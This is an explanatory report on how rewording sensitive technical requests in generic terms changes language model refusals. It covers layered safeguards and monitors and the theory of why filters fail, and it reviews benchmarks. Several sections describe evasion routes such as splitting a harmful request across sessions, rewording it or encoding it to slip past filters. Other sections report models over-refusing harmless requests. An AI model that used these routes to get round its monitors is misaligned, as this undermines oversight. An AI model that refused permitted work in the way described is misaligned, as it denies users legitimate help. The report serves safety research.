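# How rewording sensitive technical requests in generic terms affects language model responses

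## Requests, refusals and filters

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what people type. The companies that run them limit what the models may help with. Many of the hard cases are technical questions in computer security, chemistry or biology, because the same answer can help both a hospital pharmacist and a poisoner. Knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use. A refusal is a reply that the model will not or cannot do what the person asked.

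A language model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Generic rewording means replacing specific or alarming words in a request with broader or more neutral ones. This may clear up a misunderstanding about an innocent question or hide the purpose of a harmful one. The new version may also ask for less than the original, which would make an answer unsurprising. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a system handles a request before replying.

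### The layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards together. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about one of its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that each of its safety mechanisms is imperfect alone and bases its case on their combined effect, an approach known as defence in depth.

The first layer is in the model itself. After the model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further on sample requests and acceptable responses, so that it becomes likely to refuse certain requests. The same network writes refusals and all other responses, and it responds to the whole wording of a request at once rather than checking it against a list of banned questions. An alarming word, meaning a word or phrase associated with harm, can therefore make refusal more likely whatever the request means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document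 for one of the company's models, lists both real and synthetic conversations among the training material. OpenAI also gave Astra a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers high-risk, so two people who type the same sentence may get different responses.

The next check is a request-level filter, which judges one request by itself, without the answer, the user's history or other requests. The filter is usually a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Working systems seldom use a filter of exactly this kind. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over all the messages in a conversation, only to pick out text about biology and chemistry or about computer security, and sends whatever it flags to a slower model. Anthropic has likewise put a lightweight probe, which reads the numbers the network computes as it works, in front of a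 stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required. A flagged request is not always refused. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the system sends the question to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology, and the user gets that model's answer.

A generically worded question can still get a precise answer, so checking the answer probably matters more against generic rewording than checking the question. In OpenAI's system, the slower model compares the response with a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk class. Other classifiers run while the model is still writing and, if they suspect a problem, pause the text on the user's screen until a separate check confirms or clears it. The meaning of an answer such as "Yes, the second one, at full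 strength" depends on the question, so exchange classifiers judge the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced such classifiers because the company's earlier system examined outputs in isolation, which left it open to attack.

The last layer, a stateful monitor, analyses many requests together across conversations, for example everything one account has sent. OpenAI wants one because a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. An account that crosses a threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then watch it more closely, restrict it, invite its owner to apply for verified access, or close it. Verified access gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations some help that the general public does not get.

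Several safeguards protect better than one only to the extent that they fail on different requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a large overlap between monitors and refusals in 647 series of requests graded by explicitness. If alarming vocabulary triggers both the model's refusals and the monitor, a single change of wording can weaken both.

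### Two errors

A safeguard can fail through over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, or through harmful compliance, where it gives real help with a request it should have refused. Wording complicates both. For example, an everyday computing question may use the word "kill", which is the normal technical term for forcing a running program to stop and the name of the Linux command for doing so.

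| | Alarming wording | Neutral wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Harmless meaning** | "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" The model should answer. The danger is over-refusal. | "How do I close a program that has frozen?" The model should answer, and nothing in the words invites a refusal. |
| **Harmful meaning** | A request that names the injury it is meant to cause. The model should refuse, and the words point the same way. | A request with the same aim in everyday words. The model should refuse. The danger is harmful compliance. |

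A check based only on vocabulary would correctly classify bluntly worded harmful requests and blandly worded harmless ones, but it would misclassify bland harmful requests and blunt harmless ones. A test that includes only the first two kinds therefore cannot show whether a check responds to meaning or to words.

Real models sometimes refuse or block harmless requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a very large set of difficult requests and looked at where the models disagreed. One user wanted code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where "unsafe" is a standard keyword. The larger models refused and the smaller ones answered, which the researchers saw as a possible side effect of heavier safety training. In another case, a classifier around Claude 4 Opus blocked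 a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The subject seems to have triggered the block more than any violent word did, so a synonym might not have helped.

Content filters blocked harmless text and missed text they were meant to catch long before chatbots existed. Early online services blocked any text containing a string from a list of forbidden words. In 1996 America Online's profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. People also reword text to evade such lists. TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" because they believe the platform suppresses the plainer word, and some of them only want to talk about a bereavement. Trained classifiers replaced many of the lists but did not remove the problem. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit showed in 2018 that a classifier for abusive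 comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "gay", a word that appeared disproportionately often in its abusive training examples.

Developers choose how to balance the two errors, and they are fairly open about it. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band a safety margin. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the margin covered almost all of biology. A revised classifier in August cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Reducing one error does not always increase the other. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and makes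 fewer unnecessary refusals. In biology, however, Astra's score for safe responses to dual-use prompts rose from 0.911 to 0.970, while its score for not over-refusing benign prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. This is separate from the model's own over-refusal rate, although users may not notice the difference. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing for the model underneath Fable 5, while the classifiers around that model were blocking nearly every question about biology.

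The table also assumes that each request is either harmless or harmful. For computer security, Anthropic uses four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. In the high-risk class, an authorised test of a company's defences differs from an attack in who does the work and with whose permission. A user can state both in the request, but the request alone doesn't prove either.

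### Four ways of changing a request

A system administrator might ask, "How do I kill the backup process on my Ubuntu server without corrupting the file it is writing?" Rewording this question could mean any of four things.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request. An administrator who asks how to "terminate" a process needs the same answer as one who asks how to "kill" it, so if a model refuses one request and answers the other, the refusal is due to the wording.

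Rewording a request in generic terms removes detail. "How do I stop a program safely?" leaves out the operating system, the backup and the half-written file in the original question, so a good answer to it may not solve the original problem. A model that answers the generic version has not become more permissive, because it is answering a different question. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced single words with synonyms in harmless prompts that models had refused. They reported separately on prompts from which they had deleted a whole phrase, because a deletion changes the request. Across eight models, the synonyms lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points and the deletions by 4 to 50. The two sets of prompts differed, so the ranges are not strictly comparable, but combining the results would have attributed part of the larger effect of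 deletions to wording alone.

A user can also split a request into several questions. The administrator might ask which programs are running, then how Ubuntu signals a program to stop, then how to test whether a backup file is intact. Each question may be as specific as the original request, and the user can combine the details afterward. A request-level filter judges each question separately. Only a stateful monitor, or a check that reads the whole conversation, has access to all of them.

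The fourth operation keeps the technical question the same and changes the stated purpose, for example by adding "I look after this server for a school." This adds evidence about the asker, true or false, and a sensible reader would give it some weight. How much weight models give it has to be tested. In one experiment, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita appended single words that suggested authorisation, education, defence or a professional setting, and none of these classes of words lowered refusal. A single word is less convincing than a credible explanation, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of full sentences of context. Verified access programmes exist because a company can check a user's identity but not a purpose stated in a prompt.

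### Refusal and disclosure

Researchers most often report a refusal rate, the share of requests that draw a refusal. It is easy to compute, but it does not measure what people learn from the answers. Disclosure is the useful, specific information an answer contains, whether or not the answer also includes a refusal. For example, a model might reply that it cannot help with killing anything, but that if the user means a computer process, Task Manager has an "End task" button. This answer includes a refusal but still tells the user how to stop the process. If the model instead replied that there are many ways to stop a process and that the best one depends on the system, it would be complying while giving the user almost no useful information.

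Research teams count such replies differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They coded each response by what it provided rather than what it said it would do, because they had found that the two often differ. Of the responses, 17% complied fully, 4% complied partly and 77% did not comply; safety filters blocked most of the rest. Among those that did not comply, 39% still gave substantive help of another kind, such as safer information or resources, though the coding did not assess the quality of that help. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita count a response as a refusal if even one sentence explicitly declines the request, whatever else the response provides. The Task Manager reply is a refusal under their rule and compliance under Li and colleagues' rule.

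Other studies group intermediate responses with full refusals or full compliance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but merges these into "refused" and "complied" for much of its analysis. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, counts both outright blocks and "soft" refusals, meaning responses that do not substantively answer the prompt. It has also noted that non-refusals vary a good deal in risk. A generic rewording is likely to produce more intermediate responses, so the refusal rate and the amount disclosed can both fall.

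The datasets used to train filters can also equate refusal with harmlessness. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets that developers use to train guard models. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix were labeled "unharmful", and 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train were labeled "harmful". Such data gives a guard model almost no examples of answers that begin with a refusal and then provide the requested information anyway.

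### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with harmless requests show the effect of wording most clearly, because every refusal is an error and any difference in responses to two true paraphrases comes from the wording. They cannot measure how much harmful content models provide. To measure that, researchers need harmful requests, some assurance that the reworded versions still ask for the harmful thing, and a grade for the content of each answer. Without both the assurance and the grades, a fall in refusals might only mean that the reworded questions were easier to answer safely.

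Besides comparing a model's inputs with its outputs, researchers can add or remove the internal change that a word produces and see whether refusal rises or falls, which is evidence of cause. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so outside researchers mostly work on models that anyone can download. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita studied eight of these and found that the ranking of alarming words differed from model to model, so any particular result may not hold for a commercial system.

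Tests of guard models show how one layer of protection behaves, usually on text that somebody has already labelled. Many of the figures that developers publish also cover only one layer. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its safety training or filters) and a set of adaptive ones, but ran both tests without the production classifiers, so the results will tend to understate the protection of the product. Theoretical arguments can establish, under stated assumptions, that every filter of a certain type must fail on some inputs, but they don't show how often anyone sends such inputs.

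Records of real use show what people ask, how often they ask it, and how they rephrase after a refusal, at a larger scale than any laboratory study. But they don't contain matched pairs of requests that differ only in wording, and researchers can only guess what each person wanted. When a user drops an alarming word, researchers can't tell from the log whether the user was correcting a misunderstanding or disguising a purpose.

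## What theory says about filters that judge wording

A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, because a short program can read the text once and check for each phrase without error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give this as an example of exact enforcement in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. By that standard, America Online's profanity filter worked correctly when it turned away residents of Scunthorpe, a town whose name contains a banned string. The rule itself was wrong, because it banned strings of letters when the company wanted to block obscenity.

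*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules about the characters in a text, such as a ban on certain slurs, from semantic rules about its meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to break the law. Developers build guard models to enforce semantic rules, but a guard model that reacts mostly to alarming words comes close to enforcing a syntactic one. Generic rewording can make the two kinds of rule give different results, because it changes the characters and may leave the meaning the same.

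### Rules about what a program does

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program can answer it correctly for every input and always finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some questions are undecidable. The best known is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. No checker can always answer this question, because a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the checker's prediction.

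In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a program has a given property of what it computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no filter can perfectly enforce a rule against programs that print the word "Monday". For any program, a programmer can write a second one that runs the first with its output hidden and prints "Monday" if the first ever finishes. A filter that could always tell whether the second program breaks the rule could also always tell whether the first one stops, which is impossible.

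Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to language models, which can read and write code. A provider may want to block any program that works as malware, but no filter can judge every program correctly, because the rule is about the program's behaviour. Amer and colleagues show more exactly that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter for its outputs exists only when the rule is decidable. When it isn't, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter strict enough to stop everything forbidden must also block infinitely many texts that the rule permits.

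The theorem assumes programs of any length, running with unlimited time and memory. The forbidden thing must also be something a program does, and this condition matters more for technical questions in ordinary prose. In *Position* (2024), the version published a year later, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues summarize their argument as covering text in general, but they concede in the discussion above the summary that the result implies undecidability only for programs. Amer and colleagues show that extending the result to messages people read would require a reader who could carry out any encoded program exactly, without ever running out of time or memory. No human reader can do this, and they add, "It is not a theorem about persuasion." When a filter misjudges a question about stopping a backup, the cause is almost certainly something more ordinary than undecidability.

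### Replies of limited length

Real replies have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. A perfect filter therefore exists for any fixed length. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on approving programs for AI agents, likewise finds that exact evaluation is possible when inputs have a fixed length. But the table would be too large to write out, since a 30-symbol alphabet allows about 10 to the power 1,477 texts of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable rule, no single procedure can take a length limit and produce the matching filter.

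The limit on length may protect less when a model works with tools. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a language model is finite by itself but can carry out any computation once it has an external memory. Amer and colleagues reply in effect that this is not enough, because the proof requires a system that can emit every text, and a system that can compute anything may still be unable to do that. They also find an advantage in supervising actions. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will print "Monday", but a monitor that watches the printer and can halt the program will always catch it. Supervising actions suits agents better than question answering, where the harm usually lies in the text itself.

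Glukhov and his co-authors give a separate argument that still holds under the limit on length. Suppose two friends have agreed that "the roses are in bloom" means "the party is on Saturday". Anyone who wants to keep the party secret must then block the sentence about roses too. In general, if a text is forbidden, any reversible recoding of it that the reader can undo must also be forbidden. The researchers also assume that the model can recode its replies in any way a user asks, and that the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows.

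Under these assumptions, the rule must permit either every text or none. If it permitted some texts and forbade others, equal numbers of each could be paired off. That pairing would be a code in which each permitted text stands for a forbidden one. Since the model might have used that code and the reader might have the key, the rule would have to forbid the permitted texts too, which is a contradiction.

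Amer and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with the perfect table. The table enforces a fixed set of forbidden texts, but here the verdict depends on what the recipient can decode, so the same sentence about roses can be innocent for one reader and not for another.

The result depends mainly on requiring the filter to allow for every conceivable code, which is a severe requirement. If a code pairs permitted texts with forbidden ones arbitrarily, the reader needs a codebook that already contains the forbidden texts. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues accept that real users seldom know which outputs a filter permits, and that models may not follow recoding instructions reliably, although tools make this easier. The result also covers only filters that look at the output alone. They say it would not apply to a check that reads the user's messages together with the model's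 replies, as an exchange classifier does. A generic rewording is also not a code, since anyone who reads English can follow it. The dependence on the reader does carry over to rewording, because a bland answer may be very useful to someone who already has the rest of the information.

### Filters much weaker than the model

Running a guard model as large as the main model on every request would be slow and expensive, so developers make guard models smaller. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether that difference in computing power creates a weakness that training could not remove.

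In this setting, a powerful model will produce something harmful in response to certain prompts. A filter reads each prompt first and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter's developers may test the model as much as they like while training the filter, but the filter can't read the model's internal workings and must run much faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. The innocent prompts have to be varied, because a filter could memorise a short list.

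Informally, the theorem is that for any such supply of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a fixed minimum time to solve, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several and have good reason to believe they are secure, but this remains an assumption.

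The theorem shows that models of this kind exist, and its proof constructs one specially. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior". *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, replies that an external filter imposed by a body without access to the model's internals should work on any model, and that one counterexample is enough to refute this. This is a good reply to a regulator who hopes to certify a single external filter for every company's models, but a company can't learn from it whether its own model resembles the counterexample. The 2025 paper also cites a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed artificial until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a reason to take contrived flaws seriously, but judging how seriously would require a count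 of the ones that never mattered.

The theorem shows that some model defeats every weak external filter, but the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) implies that every model does. The article also concludes that the results should hold for any system that relies on filters.

The theorem also does not rule out a filter that uses little compute but has access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's lightweight probe. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires both access to the internals and computing resources comparable to the model's. Their theorem about prompts supports only the weaker claim that a filter with neither can't be guaranteed to work. They also don't prove that a probe would succeed.

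They also prove a result about filters that read the answer along with the prompt. In some cases such a filter can't separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. But the result concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. They say an output filter is trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is probably easier to recognise in technical instructions, because an expert can often see what a detailed procedure is for, so the result gives little reason to stop checking answers.

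Generic rewording poses a different problem from the one in these proofs. In the theorem about prompts, the whole harmful request is present, but the filter lacks the time to find it. A vaguely worded question may omit the detail that would reveal its purpose, and even a filter far more powerful than the model would have only those words to judge.

### Errors on ordinary traffic

Even if a filter provably makes infinitely many errors, those errors can be very rare. Amer and colleagues show this for any rule, including undecidable ones. Some texts are much more likely than others, so for any pattern of use, a finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what a model produces. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time.

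The argument shows only that such a filter exists, and to build one, somebody would still have to classify every text in the set correctly. But the argument does mean that the undecidability theorem implies no particular failure rate. A real filter might be nearly perfect or very poor on everyday requests, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

Averages over everyday requests are of little use for judging how a filter performs against people who choose their words to get past it. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, which is the share of uses that come from an adversary, times the chance that the adversary succeeds, times the smallest loss from a success. In an invented example where one use in 100,000 is adversarial, half of those succeed and each success costs at least a million dollars, the expected loss is at least five dollars per use, no matter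 how rarely the filter errs on other uses. The formula also applies to decidable rules, and none of its three inputs comes from the theorems. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers replace "the system must never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

### What a reader can infer

The proofs so far assume every text is either forbidden or permitted. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that this misses much of the risk, because a reader can work out a forbidden fact from replies that contain nothing forbidden. They propose measuring how much the replies change the reader's belief in the correct answer.

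Suppose a school is holding a quiz and doesn't want its AI assistant to give away the answers. One question is which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. A pupil who gives Jupiter a 0.1 probability of being the answer asks the assistant whether big planets turn faster than small ones. The assistant replies that the giant planets turn faster than the rocky ones and that the largest turns fastest. The assistant hasn't named Jupiter, but the pupil now gives it a probability of 0.9.

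The formula for the leakage is

leakage = posterior × log(posterior / prior)

where the prior is the pupil's belief in the correct answer before the exchange and the posterior is the belief afterwards. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Here the ratio is 9, its logarithm is 2.197, and 0.9 × 2.197 comes to about 1.98 nats.

The logarithm of the ratio alone is a standard measure of information, but it doesn't account for how likely the reader is to be right afterward. Suppose another quiz question asks in which of the last thousand years the town clock was installed. A hint that leaves about 111 possible years raises a pupil's belief in the right one from 0.001 to 0.009. The ratio is again 9, but the pupil is still more than 99% likely to guess wrong. Multiplying the logarithm by the posterior brings the leakage down to about 0.02 nats.

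| Belief before | Belief after | Ratio | Leakage (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.11 |

The third row might represent a pupil who got only a vague hint, and the last a pupil who had nearly worked out the answer already. A reply to somebody who already knows the subject adds little risk, however alarming it looks. The formula doesn't depend on whether the reply contained a refusal, so it measures disclosure more closely than a refusal rate does. It can also cover several replies at once, by comparing the reader's belief before the first reply with their belief after the last.

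Glukhov and his co-authors tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using a second language model as the reader. Average leakage was higher when that model drew inferences from ordinary-looking exchanges (0.38 to 0.95) than when it used a standard jailbreak (0.16 to 0.43), although one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant.

Leakage can be calculated for multiple-choice questions because each has one right answer and the reader's belief in it can be expressed as a number. Few real technical problems have this form. Someone who becomes confident of the right option may still lack the skill or materials to use it, so leakage in this sense is at best a proxy for danger.

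### The cost to honest users

The same paper sets out what a provider would have to do to guarantee a limit on leakage. The provider must keep the expected leakage from any single exchange below a chosen limit, ε, whichever question a user asks and for every prior belief on a list the provider has drawn up. For several questions asked in separate conversations, the limit on total leakage becomes ε times the number of questions, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. A filter that checks each request separately can't track this total, which is an argument for stateful monitors, which keep a record of earlier requests.

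Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that meets the condition. It returns the model's real reply with some probability and an empty reply the rest of the time. The probability is ε divided by the largest expected leakage any question could cause, capped at 1. If that largest leakage is 1.98 nats and the school sets ε at 0.2, the assistant may answer about one question in ten. If a pupil can ask ten questions and the school wants the same limit to cover all of them, the assistant may answer only about one in a hundred, even ignoring the dependence term.

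An honest user gets an empty reply just as often, so the assistant's expected usefulness falls by the same factor. A less crude mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and his co-authors also prove an upper bound on what an honest user can learn from an exchange under any mechanism that keeps to the limit. The bound is the sum of ε, whatever part of the user's question would remain open even to someone who knew the forbidden answer, and any shift towards conclusions the provider doesn't mind. The second term is large for a student who wants to know about Saturn's moons, so the limit has little effect, but it is zero for a student who only wants to know which planet spins fastest. Dual-use questions tend to be closer to the second case.

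The mechanism relies on empty replies revealing nothing, which they do because they occur at random. Ordinary refusals aren't random, so they can reveal information. If an assistant says "no" when a pupil asks whether the answer is Mars but refuses to comment when the pupil asks about Jupiter, the pupil can infer that the answer is Jupiter.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so the provider would need to know the worst question and the most susceptible reader to calculate it. Real systems don't make this guarantee, so they needn't give up as much usefulness as it requires. Measured trade-offs can be milder. *SNEAK* (2026) tests language models in a word game where a player sends a message that should help an ally identify a secret word without helping a rival guess it. Generic messages that only named the word's category leaked less to the rival but also helped the ally less. Human players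 were about as helpful as they needed to be while leaking substantially less than the models, so some of the models' trade-off came from a lack of skill. But a good player can exploit the different information the game gives the ally and the rival, and an assistant often has no such difference to exploit when two strangers ask the same question.

### What a vague question leaves out

The theorems don't cover what happens to an answer when a question loses detail. The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A washing machine has stopped and is showing one of 16 equally likely fault codes. The owner could ask, "My machine shows code 7. How do I fix it?" or, in generic terms, "My washing machine has stopped. How do I fix it?"

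The second question leaves out which of the 16 cases applies. The missing information is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities would identify the case. The leakage formula gives the same figure, since raising the owner's belief in the right cause from 1/16 to 1 takes 2.77 nats, or 4 bits.

The model cannot recover those 4 bits from the question, however capable it is. It can give advice that suits all 16 faults, such as switching the machine off at the wall and checking that the tap is open. It can guess a fault and be right one time in 16. It can describe all 16 repairs and leave the owner to pick the right one. Or it can ask which code is on the display and get all 4 bits in one reply.

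Real cases are seldom equally likely. If a blocked filter caused half of all stoppages and the other 15 faults shared the rest, the question would leave about 2.95 bits of uncertainty, and a guess of "blocked filter" would be right half the time. This is why an experienced repairer does well with vague questions, and a model trained on many repair forums may do well for the same reason. A generic question can therefore still get a useful answer when one case is much more common than the others, but it works much less well when the asker's case is rare.

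Replacing only an alarming word removes none of this information, and details missing from one message may be available elsewhere. If the owner mentioned code 7 earlier in the conversation, the model has all 4 bits when it answers the vague question, while a filter that sees only that question has none of them.

Suppose that one of the 16 repairs involves opening a sealed electrical unit, which the manufacturer wants only qualified engineers to attempt. A filter that sees only the generic question must treat all 16 cases the same way. Blocking the question turns away 15 owners with harmless faults, while passing it lets through the owner whose repair involves opening the unit. A larger filter couldn't tell the cases apart either. But passing the question does little harm if the model gives only advice that suits every fault, because the reply won't explain how to open the unit.

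## Experiments with harmless requests

A photographer might ask a language model, "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" or "How do I take a portrait in low light?" The two questions mean the same thing, so if a model refuses the first more often, the word "shoot" must be the cause. Paired-prompt experiments apply this reasoning to many requests by changing the words, keeping the meaning fixed and comparing the refusal rates.

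A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers send each version several times. Suppose a model refuses the "shoot" question in 4 attempts out of 10 and the "take" question in 1 out of 10, a difference of 30 percentage points. With another pair of questions, it refuses both versions 9 times out of 10, a difference of zero. The effect of the rewording is the average difference, here 15 points:

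effect = average over all pairs of (refusal rate of the original − refusal rate of the reworded version)

Subtracting within each pair removes the influence of the topic. Without pairs, prompts with alarming words might draw more refusals only because more of them concerned medicines or weapons.

Researchers usually start from prompts that a model has refused, since only those can improve. This can make rewording seem to work when it has no effect. If the model refuses a certain question half the time, a researcher might ask it once, get a refusal, reword it and get an answer, but sending the original again would also have worked half the time. To avoid this mistake, researchers send the original again alongside the reworded version and compare the new results. They also need to check that editing a prompt does not by itself change the refusal rate much, for example by replacing "light" in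 the photographer's question.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Many of these experiments draw their prompts from two public collections. One is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types, each resembling an unsafe request. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. Others ask what an alarming term means or ask about a violent event in history. Another 200 prompts are unsafe and serve as contrasts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

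The contrasts reverse the paired-prompt design. They keep the alarming word and change the meaning, for example by asking about killing a person.

Writing prompts by hand limits their number, so in 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to produce OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts in ten categories. One model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that still looked harmful, and other models removed any that seemed unsafe. Across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts. Later studies mostly use a harder subset of 1,319 prompts that several leading models of the time had refused, so refusal rates on this subset overstate how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests. Some of the labels are probably wrong, since models rather than people judged which prompts were safe.

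In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran both collections on six commercial models in August 2026. Jordan sent each prompt once and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judges, both language models from other companies, agreed.

| Model | Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
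| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

On XSTest, these rates mean that each model refused one to seven of the 250 prompts, so the models can barely be told apart. The low rates may reflect better judgement, but XSTest has been public since 2023 and developers can train their models on similar prompts. The models did much worse on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts, refusing 15% to 45% of them.

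The table covers only refusals the models wrote themselves. A classifier run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5, so it accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Opus 5 is the most permissive of the six models on this subset by its own refusals, but the third least permissive when blocked prompts are included.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies contrasts like those in XSTest to protein design. It contains 47 sets of three requests, each set describing the same task for an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one subject to special controls. A well-calibrated model should refuse very few of the requests about human proteins. Overall refusal rates among 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%, but they were a poor measure of calibration. Grok 4.20 had the widest gap, refusing requests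 about the most tightly controlled proteins 79 percentage points more often than harmless ones, although six models refused more requests overall.

The wording varies slightly within these sets. In one published set, the harmless request asks the model to "specify a protocol" and the riskiest asks it to "outline a methodology". This difference is small, but researchers run paired-prompt experiments because small differences in wording sometimes affect the response.

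### Adding and replacing single words

XSTest and OR-Bench show that models refuse some harmless prompts containing alarming words. They don't show that the words cause the refusals, because they include no paraphrases of the prompts for comparison. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with their eight open-weight (freely downloadable) models by adding or replacing one word at a time. They collected ten replies to each prompt and had another language model label the refusals.

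The first experiment added an alarming word that had nothing to do with the request. Placing the word at the end of a prompt raised refusal rates in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Every model had answered each of these 130 prompts in at least a fifth of earlier attempts. But the prompts came from a collection whose compilers had labelled them harmful, and nobody had checked the labels individually. Some of the new refusals may therefore have been correct, so the increase can't be read as a rise in over-refusal.

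Results on clearly harmless prompts exist for only one model, Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers took 20 everyday prompts that this model almost never refused and appended one of ten words, mostly slurs and sexual terms. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they appended a neutral word.

This effect is large, but it isn't purely an effect of wording. In 99% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. A gardening question that ends with a slur is an odd message, and it is hard to say what the right reply would be. But confusion doesn't fully explain the refusals. In a separate chat, the researchers asked the same model which word in a prompt did not belong. On the prompts where it reliably picked out the added word, that word still raised the refusal rate by 33 points when it came at the end.

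Replacing a word comes closer to the photographer's question, because the new word does the same job as the old one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and that an automated check also classified as harmless. Replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points, and none of those changes was distinguishable from zero.

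The larger figures measure the effect of wording only if the synonyms kept the original meaning. The language model that drafted the synonyms was supposed to ensure this. No human checked them, but two other models later compared the prompts before and after the replacements. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the replacements as the same request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. On the pairs that both accepted, refusal fell by only 2 to 16 points. That range is probably a better estimate of the effect of wording alone, though it may be a little low, since GPT-6 Luna also rejected at least 14% of the replacements of inert words and seems to judge strictly.

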